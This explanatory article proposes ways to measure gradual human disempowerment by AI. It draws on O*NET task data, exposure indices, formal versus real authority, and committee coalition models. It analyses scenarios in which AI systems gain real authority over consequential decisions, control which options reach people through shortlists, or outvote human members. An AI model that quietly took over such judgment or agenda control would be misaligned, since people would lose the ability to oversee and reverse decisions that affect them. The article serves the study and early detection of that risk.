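# Tracking gradual human disempowerment with task-level measures of delegated judgment

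## What is gradual disempowerment, and why look for it in tasks?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over economies, states and culture step by step, as AI takes over work and decisions that used to need them. Older accounts of AI catastrophe mostly describe a takeover, in which AI systems seize control within a short time. Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone seizing control. For example, a bank might let software decide on loans, a ministry might let it draft regulations, and a newspaper might let it choose stories. Each step makes sense to the people who take it, but the combined effect is that people lose influence.

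Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the idea and worked out the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Later that year they published a version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a category for arguments and proposals. The hypothesis is still an argument about what could happen rather than a finding about what has happened.

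### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and cultures currently serve the people living in them reasonably well, but that nothing guarantees this. It depends partly on explicit choices, such as how people vote and what they buy. It also depends on large institutions needing human labour and thought, because whoever runs them then has to keep many people fed, trained and willing to work. Ministers who rely on taxes from wages have a reason to want workers healthy, and a general who relies on soldiers has to consider whether they will obey. Kulveit and colleagues think these implicit restraints are easy to overlook because no society has ever been without them.

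If AI comes to supply labour and thought more cheaply, people will be needed less, and the implicit support will weaken. The explicit support will weaken too, because customers influence companies by spending money, which most people earn through wages, and strikes threaten only employers who need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues add that some institutions already reward results that are bad for people, and that AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff would. They also expect problems to spread between domains, since wealth buys political influence and political decisions move wealth. People could eventually lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and might be unable to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore treat the process as an existential risk, even though no single step has to look like a disaster.

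The hypothesis has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios all assume AI progress continues without interruption while human influence declines. Other critics doubt that human influence depends so heavily on usefulness.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose economic influence relative to AI systems, though their own material situation may keep improving. Someone could be richer than any of their ancestors and still have almost no say in what the economy produces or for whom. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer compete for resources and so lose the ability to secure what they need, in the worst case food and shelter. The difference matters for measurement because household income and poverty statistics would detect absolute disempowerment but could look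 excellent throughout relative disempowerment.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes much the same prosperous end state, but holds that the existential concern arises when people permanently lose the means to change the goals, the rules and the person in charge, "rather than whenever AI performs a task formerly performed by people". People often delegate decisions and keep those means. For example, a hospital that lets software schedule its operations, but could return to a human scheduler next month, has delegated the scheduling without losing control of it. So even a perfect count of delegated tasks would not show whether people could still take them back.

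### What the authors want measured

Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to detect gradual disempowerment early and suggest several measures. For the economy, they suggest the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the split of wealth between industries that rely heavily on AI and those that rely on people. For culture, they suggest the share of widely consumed content that comes mainly from AI. For politics, they suggest measures such as the complexity of legislation, a rough proxy for whether people can still follow it.

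The first item on that list is the most directly relevant to gradual disempowerment, but it seems hard to collect today. A statistician would need a list of corporate decisions, which companies do not keep, and rules for deciding which of them are major and which were made "primarily" by AI. If an AI system ranks forty acquisition targets and the board buys the one at the top, the minutes will record a decision by the board. Spending is easier to count, since every payment has an amount and a date, but it is still hard to tell which spending is "unsupervised". A manager might approve a monthly budget and never look at what the software buys with it.

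No one has settled on a substitute either. Moon and Boudreaux, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, wrote in April 2026 that "no widely accepted metrics exist" for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. Their paper, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), proposes some metrics that start from a description of who can carry a decision in a given organisation. Someone still has to produce that description for each organisation.

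Kulveit and colleagues leave open the research question of how to distinguish AI use that helps people get what they want from AI use that displaces their influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, uses programming as an example. If everyone has AI write all their code, they may have lost nothing important, and many will see the AI as a tool doing valuable work for them. AI adoption figures rise in the same way whether programmers are gaining or losing power over their software. The post recommends combining such figures with other evidence, such as user interviews.

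### Work as a bundle of tasks

Labour economists already have a detailed description of who does what at work, at least for the United States. They treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, where a task is a unit of work that can be described in one statement. A loan officer, for example, interviews applicants, checks their records, explains terms, and approves or refuses loans. A new machine usually takes over only some of a job's tasks, speeds up others, and leaves the rest unchanged.

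This way of thinking goes back to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). Firms and industries that bought computers also employed more college graduates. Economists called this pattern "skill-biased technical change" but had little explanation for it. To explain it, Autor and colleagues proposed taking a "machine's-eye" view of work, as a series of tasks such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy, and asking which of them a computer could do. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Nonroutine tasks are those that people know how to do but cannot write down the rules for, such as driving through city traffic or reading the handwriting on a cheque.

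A small model turned this into predictions. Let R be routine labour, N nonroutine labour and C computer capital. Output is then

Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵝ × Nᵝ, with β between 0 and 1.

The model adds computers and routine labour together, so one can replace the other unit for unit. It multiplies that sum by nonroutine labour, which becomes more productive as the sum grows. As computing gets cheaper, pay for routine work falls with it, firms buy more computers, and workers who can move towards nonroutine tasks do so. College graduates have an advantage in those tasks, so demand for them rises.

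To test the model, Autor and colleagues combined census and population surveys with the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a government catalogue of jobs and their requirements, to track American work from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, routine work declined and nonroutine analytic and interactive work grew, mostly in the industries that were computerising fastest. They estimate that these shifts explain 60% of the rise in relative demand for college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from task changes within occupations that kept the same name.

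That last result is a good reason to look for disempowerment in tasks. If people do lose influence gradually, much of the loss would presumably happen within jobs whose titles stay the same. Employment statistics would not show the change if, for example, a judge began signing what software recommends.

The distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks has held up less well. In 2003, almost any task that required judgment had to be done by a person, but machines now drive through city traffic and read handwriting. Researchers who study AI therefore tend to ask more broadly how far AI could perform or speed up a task or an occupation, and they call the resulting score exposure. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) counts a task as exposed if access to a large language model, or to software built on one, could cut the time a person needs for it by at least half without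 loss of quality. Human or AI raters judge each task.

Exposure describes potential, so a task can be highly exposed even in an office where nobody has used a chatbot. Eloundou and colleagues also state that their measure does not distinguish between AI that assists workers and AI that displaces them, which is nearly the same distinction that Kulveit and colleagues left open.

### O*NET, and the attraction of task data

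Most of this research draws its tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which succeeded the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the database holds data on 923 occupations, and for 912 of them the data come at least partly from people who do the job or from experts on it. The most relevant file here, O*NET's *Task Statements*, has 18,838 entries in the current release, about twenty per occupation, and each entry belongs to exactly one occupation. Studies that used earlier releases, including the one by Eloundou and colleagues, often give 19,265.

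Survey respondents rate the tasks for relevance, importance and frequency. A task counts as "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3 on a five-point scale; the others are "supplemental". Occupational analysts then link tasks to a shorter list of detailed work activities, which different occupations can share. O*NET also has ratings of abilities, knowledge and working conditions, including some on decision-making. The Labor Department's contractors update the database in parts. The August 2026 release added new task ratings for 205 occupations, a little over a fifth of the total.

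The first reason to look at tasks is that task data cover many occupations. O*NET includes nurses, bank clerks, air traffic controllers and kindergarten teachers in a single file, so a researcher can score them all with one set of rules. Someone who instead studied one hospital or bank closely to see where AI might be taking over judgment could learn nothing about the rest of the country.

It also provides a common vocabulary. An interview study and a company's records usually describe work in different words, but a researcher can compare them by matching both to the same task statements. The vocabulary is coarse in places. Eloundou and colleagues point out that gambling cage workers and online merchants share the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions", though cage workers hand over cash in person and online merchants may work entirely on a computer.

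A standard table also matches O*NET's occupations to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures on how many people hold each job and what they earn, so researchers can use task scores to describe workers. Eloundou and colleagues used this link to report that better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. For disempowerment, the same link would let a researcher ask how many people's work includes a given kind of decision, and whether those people are clerks or chief executives.

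Task data has some inherent weaknesses. Eloundou and colleagues concede that it is unclear how far occupations can be broken down into tasks, and that the method may miss skills that a job requires but nobody has listed. The employment figures mostly leave out self-employed and informal workers. A database of jobs also doesn't cover what people do as voters, shareholders or parents, although they exercise a good part of the influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues through those roles.

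A larger doubt is that task measures were designed for other purposes. Autor and colleagues wanted to explain the demand for educated workers, and their equation includes labour, computers and output but not who decides what to produce. The U.S. Department of Labor offers O*NET to job seekers, career counsellors, students, businesses and researchers who want to know what a job involves and what it takes to get one. Exposure scores build on both approaches. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, observes that they measure whether machines can perform a task, "not which function the human supplies".

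Disempowerment depends on who in practice makes the choices that matter to people and are hard to undo. People may keep this authority even when AI could make such a choice, because they may not use it, or may use it every day but still make the final decision. Suppose a bank's loan officers have "approve loan applications" among their tasks, and raters judge that AI could halve the time it takes. If the bank then stopped letting its officers overrule the software, neither the task statement nor the exposure score would change.

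## When has a judgment passed from a person to an AI?

A bank that stops its loan officers from overruling the software has changed who controls lending, even if the software has not improved. Describing that change is easier if we separate four questions: whether the software can assess loan applications, whether the bank uses it to assess them, whether its recommendations settle in practice who gets a loan, and whether bank policy gives it the right to approve loans without anyone's signature.

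Knowing one of these facts often tells you little about the others. If loan officers sign whatever the software recommends, the software determines the outcome without having the authority to. The opposite happens when policy lets software approve small loans alone but a branch manager rechecks every one.

Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, draw a similar distinction for AI agents that manage supply chains. They use "authority" for the decisions an agent is permitted to make and "autonomy" for how independently it makes them in practice, and they score autonomy task by task. They tested the score on a simulation of the beer distribution game, in which a chain of firms order stock from one another. More autonomy was only weakly linked to costs, and it helped firms near the factory while hurting those near the customer. They conclude that autonomy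 is separate from capability. The simulation shows that researchers could measure the two separately, but it can't show how real companies behave.

Exposure scores capture only what AI can do, and adoption figures capture only its use, so a measure of disempowerment also needs a definition of a judgment and a test for who settled it.

### Prediction and judgment

Much of what AI does inside a decision is prediction, and a person can rely heavily on predictions without giving up the decision. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, separate the two using the standard model of choice under uncertainty. Someone chooses an action x without knowing the state of the world θ. A prediction s makes some states look more likely than others, and the best action is the one that maximises the expected payoff:

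max over x of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

F(θ | s) is the probability of each state given the prediction, and u(x, θ) is how good or bad each action would be in each state. Textbooks usually take u as known. Agrawal and colleagues point out that somebody has to spend time and effort working it out, and they call this judgment.

Their example is credit card fraud. Because a bank doesn't know for certain which payments are fraudulent, it has to compare the harm of blocking a genuine payment with the harm of letting a fraudulent one through. Suppose the bank puts these at $20 and $500. It should then block any payment whose probability of fraud is above 20/520, or about 3.8%, so it blocks one that the software rates at 5%. If the bank instead puts the harm of blocking a genuine payment at $50, the threshold rises to about 9.1% and the same payment goes through, even though the software's prediction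 hasn't changed.

In their basic model, prediction has no value without judgment. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one that could turn out better or worse, and starts out with reason to prefer the safe one. A perfect forecast of the state doesn't help someone who has no idea whether the risky action is good or bad in that state, so they still take the safe action. Similarly, in radiology, software might report a 33.3% chance that a mass in a patient's liver is malignant, but someone still has to decide whether that justifies a biopsy.

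Agrawal and colleagues assume that only humans can exercise judgment. That was reasonable for the fraud detectors and image classifiers they had in mind, but it would mean that no judgment could ever pass to an AI. Language models now routinely recommend a course of action and give reasons for it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that decision support starts to work as "delegated judgement" once such proposals arrive ready for a busy manager to accept. We should therefore keep the distinction between prediction and judgment but drop the assumption that only humans can judge. A system's recommendation to do a biopsy implies some value for the patient's discomfort and for a missed cancer, even if nobody ever wrote those values down.

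In an earlier model, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) showed that people will also delegate some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved them.

### Which judgments are consequential

A consequential judgment is a choice between options, or a ruling that something is acceptable, that matters to people and is hard to undo. It is more consequential the more it affects each person, the more people it affects, and the harder it is to reverse. Choosing a font for a slide is also a judgment, but leaving it to software doesn't reduce anyone's influence over society.

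A decision's effect on each person, the number of people it affects and how easily it can be reversed can vary independently. A prison sentence has a huge effect on one person and his family, while a change to how a video site ranks its recommendations has a tiny effect on perhaps a hundred million people. A blocked card payment can go through on a second try a minute later. A refused benefit claim can formally be reversed, but a claimant who loses her flat during an eight-month appeal doesn't get it back when she wins.

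A scale based only on harm would also miss some of the decisions that matter most for disempowerment. Redrawing an electoral district affects who gets to make later decisions, even though it hurts no one on the day it happens. Whoever assigns the weights has to decide how much that effect counts, and how many small annoyances are as bad as a year in prison. Data can't settle those questions, so any number for stakes will partly reflect the values of the person who chose it.

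### Formal and real authority

Economists were thinking about bosses who sign things they haven't read well before there were language models. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Their model has a principal, such as a chief executive, and an agent, such as a division manager who proposes projects. The principal can always overrule the agent. She learns enough to pick her own favourite project with probability E, and the agent learns enough to recommend his with probability e. If she is informed, she does what she wants. If she isn't and he is, she approves his proposal, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. Her expected profit is

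E·B + (1 − E)·e·a·B, minus the cost of informing herself

where B is the profit from her favourite project and a is the fraction of it she can expect from his. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)·e, although he never has any formal authority.

Suppose a credit manager has time to study one loan file in five, and the software makes a recommendation on every file. E is then 0.2 and e is 1, so the software has real authority over 80% of the loans, even though the manager signs all of them. If her workload doubles and she can study only one file in ten, the figure rises to 90% without any change to the bank's policy.

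Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority downwards in this way, including overloaded superiors, urgent decisions and authority split between several bosses. None of them requires the superior to be lazy or foolish, since approving a proposal unread is her best option if the agent knows much more and wants roughly what she wants. Even if a were 1, so that she lost no profit by approving everything, the agent would still be choosing. Her satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that she has kept control.

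The model doesn't fit AI perfectly. Its agent needs motivating and enjoys perks, and much of the paper is about how delegation affects his effort, which has no obvious equivalent in lending software. Its principal knows either everything or nothing, whereas real managers can learn something by skimming. But the part about information seems to apply well, since software can read every file and the manager can't.

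Real authority is harder to observe than formal authority. A manager who accepts 98% of an AI's recommendations may be signing blindly, or she may be studying every file and agreeing with good software. A better test is whether the outcome would have changed if the AI had recommended something else. The test should keep the facts and predictions the same and vary only the recommendation, between options the evidence leaves open. A different weather forecast could also change where people hold a wedding, but the forecaster would not have chosen the venue. If the outcome follows the recommendation, the AI settled it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin used a coin flip to set which option the AI leaned toward. The 50 professional analysts in the study went with the AI's lean on 86% of their analytical decisions.

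Delegated judgment, then, is consequential judgment whose outcome an AI system settles in practice, whether or not anyone gave it the right to.

### Decisions that groups make

Boards, courts and parliaments make many important decisions, and no single person settles the outcome there even without AI. Moon and Boudreaux built their model for these cases using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision. Its central idea is a decisive coalition, a set of members who get their way whenever they all agree, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

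Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them. They also describe three pathways by which people lose agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems become members of the deciding group. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

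A five-person committee that decides by majority illustrates how the metrics change. Any three members can carry a vote, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way to choose three people from five, and all are human. The table shows how various changes affect these coalitions.

| Who votes | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | All human | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
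| Three people, after the loss of two seats | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Five people, choosing from an AI's shortlist | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |

Abolishing two seats is disenfranchisement, and it shows up as smaller coalitions. If those seats go to AI systems instead, which is enfranchisement, the coalitions stay the same size, but only one of the ten is all human. Six have two people and one AI, and three have one person and both AIs. Every coalition still includes a person, so the AI systems can't pass anything alone. If a third seat goes to an AI, the AI systems can outvote the people.

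A rule that requires at least one person in every winning coalition can still let the AI members decide most votes. Suppose the two AI members are copies of the same model and always vote alike, while each of the three people is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. The people will split two to one in three out of four votes on average, and the AI pair will decide the result each time they do.

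Counting only the final vote misses agenda control, so the last row of the table is identical to the first. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because people never learn about the options that the AI leaves out. One way to count agenda control is to treat the shortlisting system as a member with a veto, since nothing passes unless the system lists it first. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but each now consists of three people and the AI. The AI still can't force anything through, because every option needs three human votes.

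The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The number of minimal coalitions means little unless we also know who is in them. A committee of five people that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, made up of all five members, and people have lost nothing in that case.

In an ordinary office, where one person signs and one system recommends, counting coalitions adds little. The warning signs Boudreaux suggests in the interview are easier to apply there: how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate has the same problem as the manager's 98% acceptance rate. The time people have to decide corresponds closely to Aghion and Tirole's overload and urgency.

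### A quantity to measure

To go from single decisions to a whole economy, one can sort consequential judgments into classes, such as mortgage approvals or hospital discharges, and take a weighted average:

D = Σ(n·s·d) / Σ(n·s)

For each class, n is the number of decisions in a period, s is the stakes weight of a typical decision, and d is the share that AI settles. D is 0 if people settle everything and 1 if AI does. D depends only on the ratios between the stakes weights, so multiplying them all by ten leaves it unchanged.

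Estimating n requires counts of decisions, which lenders, courts and hospitals often keep for their own purposes. O*NET's frequency ratings are only a rough substitute, because they describe how often a worker does a task, and one task can contain many decisions or none. Estimating s requires information about a decision's effects, how many people it affects and how hard it is to reverse, plus the value judgments described above.

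The hardest term to measure is d, because exposure scores, usage logs and signed approvals don't contain it. Ideally, researchers would randomise the recommendations and see whether outcomes follow them. With two options, someone who ignores a randomly assigned recommendation will still match it about half the time, so raw agreement overstates d. The analysts' 86% agreement therefore corresponds to a d of about 0.72. Few banks would randomise recommendations on real mortgages, so researchers will often have to estimate d from simulated cases or from how decisions change when a vendor updates its model.

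*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) also treats authority as a fraction. It gives an AI's recommendation a weight between 0 and 1 and the remaining weight to an independently validated alternative, and the organisation acts on the blend. This works for the size of an investment, which can lie anywhere between two recommendations, but not for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to grant bail. Dixon's weight also differs from d in that the organisation chooses it, whereas a researcher has to measure d and may find a value the organisation didn't expect.

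### Hard cases

Suppose 200 people apply for a job, an AI shortlists three, and a manager hires one of them. The AI rejected 197 applicants, and the manager chose among the remaining three. Counting these as two classes of judgment is more accurate than counting only the manager's decision, which is all the company's records will show.

Whether the AI settled the shortlist depends on what the manager can do with it. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, observed that the organisations they studied separate the initiation and implementation of decisions from their ratification and monitoring. In those terms, the AI initiates and the manager ratifies. The manager has real control if she sometimes reads the rejected applications and sends the list back. If she never does, d for shortlisting is close to 1. It could also be high for the final choice if the list contains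 one strong candidate and two weak ones. As Park notes, a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers keep the final sign-off.

Sometimes a person sets a rule and an AI applies it a million times. If the rule is to block every payment with a fraud probability above 4%, a person has already weighed the harm of blocking legitimate payments against the harm of allowing fraudulent ones. Agrawal and colleagues describe this sort of automation as judgment encoded in a machine's behaviour. The AI makes a million predictions, but the judgment stays with whoever chose 4%. Recording a million delegated judgments would therefore be misleading. It makes more sense to count the rule once, with stakes that reflect everyone it affects.

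Now suppose the AI's rule is to remove "harmful" posts. Two systems that agree on every fact about a post could still disagree about whether to remove it, and where they do, the rule hasn't settled the case. Only cases the rule doesn't settle count as delegated judgment, so d depends on how much room the rule leaves for interpretation. One could estimate this by giving several AI systems the same cases and measuring how often they disagree. But agreement wouldn't prove the rule was clear, because systems with similar training may share the same leanings.

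Those leanings may come from people outside the organisation. Park describes three levels of control: a vendor trains the model, an organisation configures it, and a user writes the request. The organisation can rewrite its instructions but can't change the training. Park tested this on 20 two-option scenarios, comparing versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after alignment training, in which a vendor adjusts a model towards chosen values. After that training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave legitimate reasons to. So a hospital that relies on such a model may have handed some of its judgment to the vendor's staff. D counts this as delegation because the AI settles the outcome as far as the hospital is concerned, but it can't show whether people have lost influence to the AI or whether fewer people now hold that influence.

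The last case involves no AI. A welfare office replaces its caseworkers' discretion with a printed table that gives two points for each child and three for a disability, and the office pays anyone who reaches eight. The caseworkers have lost a consequential judgment to whoever wrote the table. D stays at zero, which is correct for a measure of delegation to AI. But if the office later replaces the table with a language model that reads each claim and decides, D will jump, and the model will appear to have taken the judgment from caseworkers who had lost it years before. To avoid this, a researcher could record three shares for each class of decision: those settled by the person handling the case, by a rule that people wrote, and by AI. Only the AI share is d, but a fall in the caseworkers' share would show when they lost the judgment.

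## How do economists score a task's exposure to AI?

Exposure scores already exist for every occupation in O*NET. They could serve as a proxy for d, the share of judgments that AI settles, depending on how researchers build them.

Most of the recent indices use the same method. A researcher takes a list of task statements, usually O*NET's, and writes a rubric, which is a set of rules for rating how much AI could help with a task. People or language models apply the rubric to every task. The researcher converts the ratings into numbers, averages them across the tasks in each occupation, and uses employment figures to calculate how many people hold highly exposed jobs. Each step involves choices, and some of them change the final count by tens of millions of workers.

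### Before language models

The early indices were less direct. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, at the University of Oxford, tried to predict which American jobs computers could take over. According to *The atomic structure of work* (Gao and Huang, 2026), Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand and described each with nine O*NET ratings of things computers were then bad at, such as manual dexterity and negotiation. They trained a statistical model on these labels and ratings, then used it to estimate the probability of computerisation for the other occupations.

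The economist Michael Webb compared the text of AI patents with task descriptions. If many patents described diagnosing a disease, for example, a doctor's diagnostic tasks would score high.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans started from human abilities instead. They had crowd workers rate how closely each of ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, related to 52 abilities in O*NET, such as oral comprehension. An occupation scored high if it relied heavily on abilities that the workers rated as closely related to the AI applications.

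Newer scores reverse some of the rankings from this period. Gao and Huang sorted O*NET's work activities into groups and compared old and new scores for each group. Frey and Osborne's figures imply an average automation probability of 0.70 for physical work with tools and 0.29 for planning and design. On Gao and Huang's 2026 index, which also runs from 0 to 1, the averages are 0.06 for physical work with tools and 0.50 for planning and design. Some of this reversal occurs because Frey and Osborne included mobile robots, while most newer indices cover only generative AI. Gao and Huang also cite evidence that employment in the occupations Frey and Osborne rated most exposed grew over the following decade, though more slowly than in low-risk ones.

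### Eloundou and colleagues' rubric

Most later work either copies or argues with the rubric that Eloundou and colleagues wrote in 2023. It has three labels:

- E0, no exposure: a language model saves little or no time at equal quality, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a language model in an ordinary chat window can cut the time by at least half.
- E2, exposure with added software: the model alone would not halve the time, but software that someone could build on top of it would.

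Raters separately marked tasks that needed image capabilities, and the analysis counts these as E2. "Equal quality" means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Eloundou and colleagues say the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. When they labelled tasks themselves, the threshold corresponded closely to whether a model could do the core of a task or nearly all of it.

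An occupation's score is then

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

where E1 and E2 are the shares of its tasks with each label. The half weight reflects the extra investment that new software requires. Eloundou and colleagues also report a lower bound, α, which counts only E1, and an upper bound, ζ, which counts E2 in full. In most of their analysis, O*NET's core tasks count twice as much as supplemental ones.

Here is how this works for an invented loan officer with ten tasks. The labels are guesses at what a rater might have chosen in 2023.

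| Task | Weight | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview applicants in person | 2 | E0 | 0 |
| Check applicants' credit records | 2 | E2 | 0.5 |
| Write a summary of each application | 2 | E1 | 1 |
| Work out repayment schedules | 2 | E2 | 0.5 |
| Approve or refuse loans | 2 | E2 | 0.5 |
| Meet customers to settle complaints | 2 | E0 | 0 |
| Write to customers who have missed payments | 1 | E1 | 1 |
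| Draft advertisements for loans | 1 | E1 | 1 |
| Visit properties offered as security | 1 | E0 | 0 |
| Train new staff | 1 | E0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 16 and the weighted scores to 7, so β is 7/16, or about 0.44. Counting only E1 gives an α of 4/16, or 0.25, and counting E2 in full gives a ζ of 10/16, or about 0.63. If 300,000 people hold this job, a count of workers with exposure above 0.5 will include none of them under β and all of them under ζ. Approving or refusing loans, the only task on the list with much power over anyone's life, contributes 1/16 to β, the same as drafting advertisements.

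Using β, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed. By the human raters' labels, 3% of workers had over half their tasks exposed if only existing chat tools counted, and 49% did if added software and image tools counted in full. Occupations that rely on programming and writing scored higher, and those that rely on science and critical thinking scored lower.

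The human raters knew language models well because they had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, but they mostly rated activities without knowing which occupation they belonged to. GPT-4 also rated the tasks, and its labels agreed with the human ones about 66% of the time on β. Eloundou and colleagues didn't study the disagreements rigorously, but they noticed that both the people and the model tended to get "stuck" on a few kinds of task. One kind was tasks where a rule or norm calls for human oversight, judgment or empathy, such as making decisions. If that impression is right, the ratings are least reliable for the tasks that matter most for disempowerment.

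### How much do the choices matter?

Later indices change the threshold, the raters or the list of tasks. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) lowers the threshold to a 25% time saving beyond existing productivity tools, and uses surveys of British workers about what their jobs involve. By 2023/24 nearly all UK jobs had some exposure on this index, but only a minority had high exposure.

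In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) tested how much such choices change the result. They used seven open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, to rate all 18,796 O*NET tasks. Their rubric keeps the labels and the 50% threshold but assumes a 2026 AI agent that can browse the web, fill in forms and work in ordinary office software.

They then varied the credit, which Eloundou and colleagues had set at 0.5, for tasks that need added software or image tools. The table shows the number of American workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5.

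| Credit | Eloundou and colleagues' ratings | Mouchel and colleagues' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

Under the newer ratings, more workers are exposed if only present abilities count, and fewer are exposed if unbuilt software counts in full. The seven models were much less likely than GPT-4 to predict that such software would do the job. They put between 12% and 24% of tasks in the added-software and image group, compared with 41% for GPT-4. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much weight to give unbuilt software, because the answer depends on what the index is for.

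The count of exposed workers also depends on how much context the models receive. For the figures above, the models received news and research passages and information about typical working conditions, and had to split each task into smaller steps. Without these additions, the same models put 69.0 million workers above the threshold instead of 39.0 million.

Mouchel and colleagues also made a version that weights the models' ratings to fit records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Since most tasks have no recorded use, about half the weight went to the model that gave the lowest ratings. In this version, court reporters fall from 0.96 on the 2023 index to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86. The share of workers in highly exposed occupations falls from 4.7% to 0.5% among the lowest-paid fifth and rises from 34.2% to 38.4%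 among the best-paid fifth.

Comparing scores from different indices can therefore give a misleading picture of a trend. A paediatrician's score could drop by nine-tenths between two studies just because the researchers changed their method, even if nothing changed in the clinic.

### Splitting exposure into three axes

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) argue in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, a George Washington University working paper, that a single exposure score mixes up separate obstacles. AI may be unable to do the thinking, the work may be physical, or rules may restrict the use of AI. They rate each obstacle from 0 to 4.

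| Level | Cognitive complexity | Deployment difficulty | Regulatory restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Self-evident | Purely digital | No barrier |
| 1 | Procedural | Sensing or moving around | Social or market norm |
| 2 | Contextual judgment | Handling objects in a controlled setting | Professional standards or liability |
| 3 | Expert synthesis | Handling objects in an unpredictable setting | Statute |
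| 4 | Discovery or creation | Fast coordination of senses and movement | Act that requires a person by definition |

They also break O*NET's tasks into smaller activities, which gives 23,850 items to rate. For example, "Diagnose and repair heating systems" is split into diagnosis, which takes judgment but can be done on a screen, and repair, which follows a procedure but must be done by hand. Three language models rate each item separately. If their ratings differ, each model is given the others' reasoning and rates the item again, and the majority label is used.

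To turn the ratings into shares of the economy, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga weight each activity by the number of people in the occupation and the time they spend on it. Their main estimate is that 40.2% of US labour time is within AI's reach, counting only work that is at cognitive level 2 or below, purely digital, and free of professional or legal barriers. They describe this work as within current reach in the abstract, but a timeline later in the paper puts it about a year away. Counting all work at levels 0 to 2, regardless of the other two conditions, raises the share to 93.7%, and most of the difference is physical work.

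Cognitive level 2, called contextual judgment, sounds like what a measure of disempowerment needs. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga define it as "weighing tradeoffs, adapting to context, or choosing among reasonable alternatives". They separate the levels by asking what a manual for the work could contain. For procedural work, it could contain complete instructions. For contextual judgment, it could contain only guidelines, and two workers might produce different but equally valid results. For expert synthesis, it could only refer the reader to a specialist.

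Contextual judgment takes up 42.7% of labour time and accounts for more than half of the headline figure. If the count stops at procedural tasks, purely digital work without professional or legal barriers comes to only 16.2%. The other 24 percentage points of the headline figure are work in which people currently choose between reasonable options at a computer, with little in law or professional rules to stop AI from helping.

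This measures discretion, but a consequential judgment also has to matter to people and be hard to undo. A florist who picks flowers for a website and a housing officer who picks which of two families gets a flat are both choosing among reasonable alternatives. The definition of expert synthesis includes high-stakes decisions under real uncertainty, but it also includes work that only needs specialist knowledge. Adding up level 2, or levels 2 and 3 together, would therefore count many judgments that aren't consequential.

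The boundary between procedural and contextual items is also blurry. Disputes over it made up 47% of all disagreements on the cognitive axis and affected 18% of all items. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga point out that these disputes hardly affect exposure, because AI can help a lot with both kinds of item. They are right about exposure, but the disputes matter for delegated judgment because the boundary separates following instructions from deciding.

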